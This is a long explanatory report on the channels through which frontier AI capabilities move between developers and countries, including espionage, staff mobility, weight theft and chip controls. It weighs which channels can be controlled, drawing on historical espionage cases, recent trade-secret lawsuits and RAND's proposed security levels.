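# Which channels of frontier AI capability transfer can be controlled

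## What moves between AI developers, and what counts as control

A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the best of its time. A few American companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, build the leading ones, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI follow some months behind. The ability to build or run these models spreads when researchers change jobs, hackers copy files, companies publish their work, and smugglers carry chips across borders. Developers want to slow this spread to protect their investment, and governments want to slow it for reasons of military and economic power. People disagree about whether the spread does more harm than good, and the answer may vary by capability. What developers and governments can do to control it depends first on what is being transferred.

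### What goes into a model and what comes out

People usually describe a trained model as the product of algorithms, data and compute. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, Helen Toner used this breakdown to classify what a thief might want from an AI company (Toner 2026). She runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

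Algorithms are the methods for designing, training and running a model. Many are public, and those that companies keep to themselves are known as algorithmic insights or algorithmic secrets. Toner describes a secret as often taking up a few sentences, "perhaps a single sentence", in an internal document or a chat channel. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts insights by when they apply. Some shape the training itself, such as a new network design or a better way of cleaning data. Some improve a model after its main training, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Others make the finished model cheaper to run or improve its output.

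The same study cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer cut off from a full year of new methods would need about 2.8 times as much compute (2^(12/8)) for the same result. That gain comes from the whole field's work, and a single leaked method usually provides only part of it. Unlike methods that can be written down, tacit knowledge (the skill that comes from practice) usually moves only when people do.

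Training data for a frontier model includes text collections of several trillion words, examples written by people, rankings of competing answers, and text produced by other AI models. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models. It comes from thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre. Chip designs are trade secrets too, but Toner points out that a thief can do little with them without a leading-edge factory, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, operates the great majority of those.

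Training turns these inputs into weights. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes weights as the learned numerical values that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes. Anyone with that file can run and alter the model without the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers that it or a partner controls, and customers send requests through an API, a programming interface that returns only the model's answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

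Thieves have already targeted all three inputs. Toner lists three cases. In 2023, an intruder read OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its methods. In January 2026, a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April 2026, hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data. None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model.

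### The channels

| Channel | What moves | Who holds it beforehand | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against research | Training methods, plans, internal discussions | The developer, across its staff, code and documents | A method |
| Staff changing employer or country | Remembered insights and tacit knowledge | The individual researcher | A method, with some of the skill to apply it |
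| Theft of a trained model | The weight file | The developer, and any partner that runs the model for it | A finished model |
| Distillation (training one model on another's answers) | Answers to large numbers of queries | The developer that sells access | An input: training data |
| Open publication | Weights, papers, code | The developer, until release | A finished model from weights, a method from papers |
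| Smuggled chips | Hardware | Chip sellers, server makers, resellers | An input: compute it owns |
| Rented chips | The use of hardware that stays where it is | The data-centre operator | An input: compute for as long as it pays |

The last column matters because a stolen model is useful immediately but is eventually surpassed by newer ones, while a method carries over to every later model the recipient trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training on human preferences. An outsider who had learned the technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model they built from then on. They conclude that certain insights are, in some respects, more valuable than any single set of weights.

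Transfers of AI capability can pose very different policing problems. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips to China through a front company, ALX Solutions. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the alleged scheme involved at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, paid for by companies in Hong Kong and China instead of the stated buyers. Every shipment needed a seller, a carrier and a payment, all of which left records.

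In 2022, researchers published the finding that developers with a fixed amount of compute should train a smaller model on more data, and it changed how developers planned their training runs. If the finding had stayed secret, an employee could have passed it on in a few seconds of conversation.

US law can reach both cases. An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to a foreign recipient. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines a shipment out of the country as an export. It also covers a conversation that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which it calls a deemed export. Not everything the rules cover needs a licence, and published information falls outside them. The dinner conversation could therefore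 break the law in principle, while the same sentence in a published paper would not. In practice, customs officers can open a crate but have no equivalent way to inspect a dinner conversation.

### Control as delay, reduction or added cost

A measure controls a channel if it makes the transfer later, smaller or more expensive than it would otherwise have been. It need not prevent the transfer completely, since few measures do.

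The value of a delay depends on what RAND calls the shelf life of an insight, which is how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it independently. Some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years. If a rival would have found a technique by itself in three months, secrecy can delay that rival by at most three months.

Even the most successful case of outright denial fits this modest definition. Since 2019 the United States and the Netherlands have kept China from buying extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP judges that the policy has held and that China still cannot make chips of the 5-nanometre generation at scale. But Chinese buyers spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the major foreign makers of chipmaking equipment,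 and Chinese factories have reportedly upgraded older machines to keep producing 7-nanometre chips. The ban has delayed Chinese chipmaking as a whole rather than stopped it, though the delay has been long and, from the US point of view, valuable.

### Four questions for every channel

Channels differ in how far anyone can delay, shrink or tax them, and four questions bring out most of the difference:

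1. Does the transfer pass a point that someone can police?
2. Can anyone detect it?
3. Can one leak be copied without limit?
4. What else does the recipient need before it can use what it got?

Chips can be controlled at several points. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, that the extreme-ultraviolet machines it relied on came only from the Dutch company ASML, and that Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. A data-centre operator can also disconnect a customer. A developer holds its model weights on its own servers and can guard them until it publishes them. Visas and employment contracts can restrict the movement of people, but civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do with either.

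Ideas are especially hard to control. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulating them is extremely difficult, would probably stifle much of the benefit of AI progress and would invite abuse, so classification should be limited to a few narrow and dangerous areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less pessimistic about what companies can do themselves. They consider insights harder to protect than weights, but think ordinary good practice, such as sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, already removes much of the risk. The two positions are compatible because a firm can keep an idea secret for a while even if no government can regulate it.

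The channels fall in a similar order by how easy they are to detect. A data centre that trains frontier models can cover several football fields and draw over 100 megawatts, and one estimate put the number of that size in 2023 at around 140. Chips can be counted when they leave the factory but are much harder to follow abroad. US officials who want to check on chipmaking equipment in China need advance permission from the Chinese authorities, may wait weeks or months, and then visit under escort. Copying several terabytes of weights is a large enough operation that a defender has some chance of noticing. Once the weights are stolen, a single copy runs on relatively little compute, and the computer running it is extremely difficult to find. A sentence that someone remembers leaves no trace unless its effects later show in a rival's product.

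A single leak matters more for files and ideas than for chips, because files and ideas can be copied without limit. Chip capacity that one actor is using is unavailable to everyone else, so a smuggler who gets a thousand chips through has moved only a thousand chips' worth of compute. NTIA notes that a developer cannot rescind access to weights it has released. The French company Mistral, for example, distributed one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point from which to withdraw it. In the 1970s, the US government also tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Chip controls can therefore remain mostly effective even if some chips get through every month, whereas a control on a secret may have to succeed every time.

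A recipient also needs absorption, the ability to put acquired technology to use, which depends on its own skills, equipment and organisation. To use model weights, it needs little beyond chips to run them on. It can use a training recipe only if it has the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, although a recipient without them might sell the recipe to someone better equipped. Andrew Lohn, who works with Toner at Georgetown, gives the example of lithography machines in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to a US congressional commission. Building one is difficult even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. Lohn also warns that as companies rewrite their internal knowledge so that AI systems can use it, more of that experience is stored in files, which can be stolen. The need for absorption may therefore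 be less of a barrier in future than it has been in the past.

### The costs, and the recipients a measure misses

Every control imposes burdens, often on people other than those who chose it. The simplest burden is the money needed for secure buildings, vetting, and inspectors for an export-control agency that Lohn describes as underfunded.

Slower research is harder to quantify. At RAND's stricter protection levels, a company would restrict remote work and foreign travel and review what staff post on social media. At the strictest, it might house researchers on site. The 20 experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such measures. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth that expense.

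Companies bear the cost of sales lost to controls. China's share of ASML's sales of deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before the banned one, rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024, which gives some idea of what a wider ban would cost the firm. The loss may be smaller than it looks for AI chips. The House committee argues that chip factories and memory suppliers are already short of capacity, so chips not sold to China can be sold to American buyers. API providers can also lose business, because filters strict enough to catch misuse block some legitimate customers.

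Losing staff may be the most self-defeating effect of controls. Toner wants companies to have clearer legal room to vet and monitor employees with access to secrets, but warns against "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures", given how much foreign nationals contribute to American AI. Lohn observes that US policies that repelled foreign researchers have already helped China's recruiters. Controls can also strain alliances when the chokepoint is abroad. A ban on Dutch machines requires either Dutch agreement or American rules that restrict Dutch trade without it. The MATCH Act, a bill that the House committee supports, would have Washington seek agreement first and use such rules to fill any remaining gaps.

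A measure can also be worthwhile against one recipient and useless against another. RAND grades attackers from an amateur with a few days and $1,000, through cybercrime groups and industrial spies with around ten professionals and $1 million, up to a state's top-priority operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and as much as $1 billion. Defences that stop the criminals may only inconvenience the state. Chip controls, by contrast, hinder a government or company that wants to train its own frontier models, but do little about a criminal group that needs only enough hardware to run a stolen copy.

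Controlling transfer to rival firms is a separate problem. A trade-secret lawsuit can restrain a competitor in the same country, but it is a weak remedy across borders and has little effect on a foreign intelligence service. The deemed-export rule has the opposite gap. It restricts what an American company may tell a foreign engineer in its own US office, but it does not apply when a US citizen takes the same knowledge to a domestic competitor.

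## Espionage against research methods

Espionage against research means taking methods, plans or technical documents without the owner's consent. The thief may be a hacker, an agent of a foreign intelligence service or an employee acting alone. Staff who change jobs and lawfully take their skills with them are a separate channel. Few thefts of AI research are publicly known, and it is too early to tell what the thieves gained. Older cases are better understood because, after the Cold War, historians and economists could use Soviet and East German records to estimate what stolen research was worth.

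### The Soviet atomic bomb

Spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. The most valuable item was the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, each supplied it without knowing about the other. Both also reported on ways to separate uranium isotopes. Other spies sent plant designs from Oak Ridge, where the project enriched its uranium, and a 162-microgram sample of uranium-235.

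The stolen implosion design mattered so much because the Soviet Union was short of high-grade uranium ore, most of which the Western allies had bought up. The Soviet Union could make plutonium from the ore that remained, but separating enough uranium-235 from it for a simpler type of bomb would have been slow and expensive. The simpler type does not work with plutonium, so implosion was the only quick way to build a bomb.

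Soviet scientists had to check what the papers described before building it. The documents might have been American disinformation, and the project's leaders had reason to think they would be killed if the first test failed. The scientists had two independent sources for the design, which helped. They also repeated measurements and calculations, and used the Smyth Report, an official history the US government published in August 1945, as an outline of the problems they would have to solve.

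The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway judges that it could have built a bomb without spying by 1951 or 1952, so spying saved two to three years. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin thinks that checking the stolen information took so much work that the spies may have saved no time, though they certainly removed uncertainty. Holloway's figure is an informed guess, but it seems more likely, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. Neither historian doubts that the Soviet physicists were capable. They had made good progress on chain reactions by 1941, before the spies delivered much.

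Even a gain of two or three years can matter. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, in part because he expected his own bomb to deter the Americans.

### East German industrial espionage

The bomb was a single project backed by the whole state. The best evidence of how espionage affects an ordinary economy comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service ran informants in West German companies and laboratories and recorded what they sent.

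Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, matched the information in the records for 1970 to 1989 to industrial sectors and compared it with the gap between West and East German total factor productivity, which is the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The gap narrowed more in sectors that received more stolen information, as would be expected if espionage worked. According to a summary in ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information cut the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

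Glitz and Meyersson estimate that, for the economy as a whole, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. If the ratio was 0.50, for example, it would have been about 0.43 without it. That is a large gain from an intelligence service, though East Germany remained far less productive than West Germany.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The Stasi did not choose its targets at random, and it may have spied hardest for industries that the state was already trying to improve. The estimate also differs between versions of the study. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of the research, puts the growth in the gap without espionage at 9.5 per cent.

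A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit from East Germany's espionage, so an AI developer that stops nine leaks in ten may still lose most of the value. The benefit was largest in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German frontier. Chinese AI developers are also close to the frontier, a few months behind the American leaders.

### Copying aircraft

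Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that stealing military technology yields less than it used to. A modern weapon has so many interacting parts that a small flaw in one can ruin the whole weapon. Builders learn to avoid such flaws through years of testing, and much of what they learn stays with particular teams and facilities, so a spy who steals the drawings doesn't get it. Before the First World War, Germany could build a rival to Britain's new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, within a few years by using its existing shipyards and steelworks. China had far more help from espionage when it developed the J-20 stealth fighter, since hackers had taken large amounts of data on American aircraft. It still struggled for years, and the first J-20s flew with Russian engines.

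The Soviet Tu-4 bomber looks like a counterexample. In 1944, three American B-29s, the most advanced bombers of their day, made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Stalin ordered an exact copy. Andrei Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, measured its tens of thousands of parts, and kept the other two for flight tests and reference. Even matching the sheet metal was difficult, because American mills rolled it to thicknesses in inches and Soviet mills used millimetres. The copy flew in May 1947, about two years after the order, and Soviet factories built more than 800.

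Unlike a spy with a set of files, Tupolev had complete aircraft to measure, the resources of a command economy, and an engine industry that had built American designs under licence in the 1930s. The B-29 was also much simpler than a stealth fighter. So the Tu-4 is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's argument, but it shows that complexity makes copying harder without ruling it out. The J-20 is further evidence of this. Since Gilli and Gilli wrote, China has fitted it with Chinese engines and built it in large numbers. Delay also made the Tu-4 less valuable, because American companies were flying jet bombers by the time it flew.

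A training method that can be described in one sentence has almost none of the complexity that protects a fighter jet from being copied, but the systems that run thousands of chips as one computer have a great deal of it.

### Thefts from AI companies

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, according to a July 2024 report in the *New York Times*. The hacker took details of how the company designed its technology but did not reach the systems where it builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. Executives decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken no customer data, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Nobody has shown publicly that a competitor used the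 material, but such use would be hard to detect because a borrowed method is seldom visible in a finished model.

The Linwei Ding case is much better documented. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres, which gave him legitimate access to the documents he later took. These contained complex engineering knowledge about Google's own AI chips, the systems that join thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and the software that distributes work across the chips.

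According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than 1,000 files this way from May 2022 to May 2023. In the same period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he then founded another, Zhisuan. He sent colleagues there a document containing the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", which referred to Google's computing platform.

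Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his network history only after learning, later that month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China.

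A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. In August the judge acquitted him of the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft will do so. The judge ruled that prosecutors had not tied any of Ding's Chinese associates to the state or shown that he meant to hand the secrets to officials, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google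 engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The maximum prison sentence was ten years on each theft count.

Ding is appealing. In October the US government also imposed sanctions on five Chinese organisations connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can reach companies that an American court cannot, and the government can impose them without proving a link to the Chinese state beyond reasonable doubt.

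China seems to have gained very little from the theft. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Gilli and Gilli would predict that documents of this kind yield little, but the case is a weak test of their view because Google stopped Ding before his company had built much.

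Ding is also a poor example of a typical spy. A former US defence official told The Wire China that Ding had gone on "a marketing spree", advertising the technology he was accused of stealing. A professional who memorised one result and never mentioned it would be far harder to catch, so court cases are better evidence about careless thieves than about the total amount of theft. The other cases of 2026 add little. In one, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona was sentenced to time served for conspiring to steal semiconductor design data rather than AI research.

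### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A developer can keep its model weights on a few servers and forbid copies anywhere else, but it cannot do this with a method its researchers use every day. The same training recipe may exist in code, a design document, a chat thread and the memory of everyone who worked on it, and a thief needs only one of these. In their RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways of stealing such ideas. Most also apply to weights, but they added six that matter mainly for ideas, including drawing an employee into conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and approaching former staff.

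The experts consulted worried most about people. Several kinds of attack seemed feasible even for an amateur, because they exploit mistakes such as an exposed password or a badly configured server. A newer worry is that an AI assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets when answering another team's question.

An idea's value also doesn't predict how easily it can be protected. A large training system takes tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it awkward to steal. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough that participants in RAND's workshop thought an overheard phone call could have revealed it. Outsiders can also infer some ideas from the product, without stealing anything. OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, made it obvious that models could improve by working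 through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method.

RAND sets out measures to protect ideas at five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last. The levels are cumulative, and they assume the company already protects its weights, since anyone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

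| Level | Examples of what the company adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that detects intruders on important computers | Very small |
| SL2 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; encrypted devices and messages; exit procedures for leavers; protection for whistleblowers | Small |
| SL3 | Formal compartments, each with its own access list; no personal devices or removable drives; limits on copying text and taking screenshots; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
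| SL4 | Networks with no outside connection; two people present to open the most sensitive material; no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere; shielded rooms; planted false details that help trace a leak | Changes how the company works |
| SL5 | Government-style clearance; nobody with access to two of the top compartments; no remote work on protected ideas; separate hardware suppliers for each compartment | Security comes before keeping the work going |

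RAND places insiders like Ding at SL3. Google already had some of the measures at that level, including restricted access to sensitive documents and a system for detecting data leaving the network. Ding got past them by copying text into a notes application. Limits on copying text might have stopped that method, but no measure in the table stops an employee from remembering what they read.

The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 and about the need for compartments. They disagreed about physical defences such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Those from the intelligence world mostly thought these defences essential against a foreign state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

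### How much a stolen idea can be worth

A stolen idea helps the thief only until they would have had it anyway. Suppose that without the theft the thief would have discovered the idea after D months or read it in print after P months. With the theft, they can start to apply it after C months of checking and adapting. If applying it takes equally long either way, then

time saved = min(D, P) − C

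where min(D, P) is the smaller of the two. Since C cannot be less than zero, the theft never saves more than the time until independent discovery or publication, whichever comes first. The benefit ends even sooner if a better idea replaces the stolen one. Holloway and Gordin's disagreement about the Soviet bomb is largely about C: Gordin thinks the checking may have used up the whole advantage.

Suppose a rival that spends $50 million a month on training steals a method that gets 1.5 times as much out of each unit of compute. The rival would have found the method itself in 12 months, but the developer plans to publish it in 9. The rival needs 2 months to check and adapt what it stole, so the theft saves it 9 − 2 = 7 months. In each of those months it gets $75 million worth of training for $50 million, which makes the theft worth 7 × $25 million = $175 million. If the developer never published,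 the theft would save 12 − 2 = 10 months and be worth $250 million. Keeping the method secret after month 12 would not deny the rival anything more, because it would have its own version by then.

The same numbers can be used to estimate the effect on the capability gap. Better algorithms have halved the compute needed every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. A 1.5-fold gain equals 4.4 months of algorithmic progress (12 × ln 1.5 / ln 3), but only 1.8 months of the combined growth of about fifteenfold a year. The rival therefore moves 1.8 months closer to the frontier and keeps that gain for seven months.

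The bound applies to a single stolen idea, but a spy may steal many. If the rival would have worked on several of them in parallel, the theft saves only as much time as the slowest would have taken. If each idea builds on the last, the savings can add up. The most serious case is a spy who stays in place and passes on every new method. The rival then never falls more than about C months behind on methods, however fast the developer moves, and could take the lead if it has more compute. Finding a spy who still has access is therefore usually more valuable than preventing the loss of any single document.

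Even a few months gained by stealing an idea could do great harm if the idea made it easier to build a weapon, or if the two sides were close to a capability that would give a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy slows the company that practises it. If compartments and checks reduced a developer's algorithmic progress by a tenth, the developer would lose 1.2 months of progress every year, and the loss would accumulate. The one-tenth figure is only illustrative, since the actual slowdown will vary with the company and the measures. The leak in the example reduced the developer's algorithmic lead by 4.4 months at its worst, but only for seven months. The precautions would set the developer back by more than 4.4 months in under four years.

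Suppose a rival has a spy with standing access to a developer whose methods are 8 months ahead, and the two otherwise progress at the same speed. Without the controls, the spy cuts the lead to about 2 months. With fully effective controls, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year and stays above 2 months for five years. So strict compartments make sense for a company that expects a determined state to place a spy inside it, but much less sense for one worried about an occasional leak to a competitor.

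Compartments also separate people who need to talk to each other. The Manhattan Project kept most of its workers from knowing what they were making, but at Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer insisted that scientists discuss the bomb's problems freely because he thought they would solve them faster. They probably did, but the spies Fuchs and Hall were among those scientists. AI researchers face a similar choice. A gain in one part of training often depends on changes in another, so RAND's SL5 rule that nobody may enter two top compartments would make finding such gains very difficult.

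Secrecy's harm to safety is harder to measure in months. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training method and data, citing both competition and safety. Outside researchers can still test such a model's behaviour, but they cannot check whether its training taught it to behave well only when tested. Safety methods also spread more slowly if companies treat them as trade secrets. In a small example of the same problem, the public and the government learned of the 2023 breach more than a year late. Outsiders have trouble telling whether secrecy is protecting a company from spies or from embarrassment.

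Some of this conflict is avoidable. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers among its SL2 measures, and a company can admit outside safety evaluators to a compartment under the same rules as its staff. It can also publish a method that makes models safer while withholding one that only makes them cheaper to train, though many methods do both. Secrecy tends to last longer than the reasons for it. Alex Wellerstein, who wrote *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, warns scientists in other fields that such controls are slow to go away. For most AI methods, a company could address this by giving each secret an expiry date based on how soon rivals are likely to rediscover it. If rivals will probably find a method within a year, the company has little reason to keep its own safety researchers, or anyone else's, from reading about it after that.

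## Researchers who change employer or country

A researcher who resigns without taking any files still remembers which mix of training data worked best and which experiments failed. This can save a new employer from spending millions of dollars repeating those failures. The researcher also has tacit knowledge, such as a feel for why a training run has become unstable and what to change first. The remembered results may go out of date within months, but the skill lasts much longer because someone who has run a large training project can run another with newer methods. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025, after about 17 years, to lead AI research at the Chinese company ByteDance. His experience of managing AI research was probably worth more to ByteDance than any single Google method he remembered.

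### What a trade-secret suit can stop

US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law doesn't protect an employee's general skill, and a rival who discovers the same thing independently breaks no law. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court cannot bar someone from a job merely because of what they know, so the former employer needs evidence that the person has taken or used a secret, or threatens to.

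A lawsuit can quickly restrict one person suspected of taking files. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he was taking its secrets to a new job at OpenAI. Within days, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from any role there involving generative AI, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). For an AI engineer, that is close to a ban on taking the job. Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI has said he never worked for it.

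xAI had much less success against the new employer. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, and Lin dismissed the case the following February. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. xAI tried again, concentrating on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the case for good in June. She ruled that employers routinely ask candidates about past work and that doing so does not amount to asking for secrets, according to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A job interview is therefore a lawful occasion on which a good deal of knowledge can pass.

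If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used what Li allegedly took. The law firm Beck Reed Riden writes in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that this might have been the harder task. The evidence would probably have had to come from OpenAI's internal records.

Apple's dispute with OpenAI shows what a stronger case can achieve, although it concerns consumer devices rather than models. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI then agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices and not to use the disputed secrets (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026).

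OpenAI countersued Apple in November, alleging that Apple obtained OpenAI's hardware plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. Apple denies this. In the same filing, OpenAI said that 400 people had joined it from Apple, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). Forensic images can reveal copied documents, but no court will order several hundred engineers to stop using what they learned at Apple.

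Cross-border lawsuits tend to produce compensation only after the knowledge has gone. *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (Brazil, 2025) recounts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had hired 100 employees from Taiwan's TSMC by 2003. TSMC sued twice, and SMIC paid to settle both times. SMIC later became China's leading chipmaker. Its later progress owed much to Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director. TSMC had already sued him in Taiwan for helping Samsung, and the courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. He joined SMIC in 2017.

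### California and non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. It avoids the problem of proof, because the former employer need only show where the person now works. California has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered there. So a departing employee may join a direct competitor but may not take proprietary information along (Hines, 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*). Employers have to rely on access controls, exit procedures and lawsuits over files.

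Michigan began to enforce non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old antitrust law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed employers about 8 per cent less often than inventors in comparable states. In later work, Marx and colleagues found that enforcement also drove inventors, including some of the best, to states that did not enforce the clauses.

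California's ban on noncompete clauses helps the leading American developers catch up with one another, which shortens any one company's lead but probably speeds up the group. Changing the rule would mostly delay transfer between American companies. It would do little about transfer to China, since an American court cannot make a company in Beijing dismiss anyone. British courts enforce reasonable noncompete clauses, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was keeping some staff in Britain out of rival firms for up to a year on full pay. Many AI methods lose their value within a year, but the researcher's skill remains largely intact, and the company has paid a year's salary for no work.

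### Britain's ban on the emigration of artisans

From 1719, British law punished anyone who recruited skilled workers to go abroad. Artisans who ignored an official warning to come home could lose their property and their rights as subjects. Later acts raised the penalties for recruiters and banned the export of textile machinery.

Samuel Slater apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines. In 1789 he sailed to New York, concealing his trade and carrying no machines or drawings. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown had already bought imitations of Arkwright's machines, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them with local craftsmen and had them spinning by December 1790. By the end of 1809 the United States had 62 working cotton mills, and several of their founders had trained with Slater.

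Britain's ban on the emigration of skilled workers made recruiting them risky and probably deterred some from leaving. It could not stop determined workers, because port officials could not reliably tell a spinner from a farm labourer. David Landes, in *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969), puts the number of skilled British workers on the Continent by 1825 at two thousand or more. The ban also discouraged those who had left from returning, since they risked punishment. Parliament repealed it in 1824 but restricted machinery exports until 1843, which suggests that it found machines easier to control than people. Britain remained the leading cotton producer for decades after both restrictions ended.

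### The expulsion of Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He advised the US military during the Second World War, and in 1945 he went to Germany to question German rocket scientists. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having been a Communist, and the army withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, the US government ordered his deportation but also forbade him to go, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. It kept him under surveillance for five years and let him leave in 1955, during talks that also freed American airmen held in China.

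The delay made Qian's military secrets older but did little to reduce his ability to plan a rocket programme and train others to run it, which China lacked. He became the founding figure of the country's missile and space programmes. Soviet engineers and other returning scientists also contributed, and China's first missile was a copy of a Soviet one, so Qian probably sped up the work rather than made it possible.

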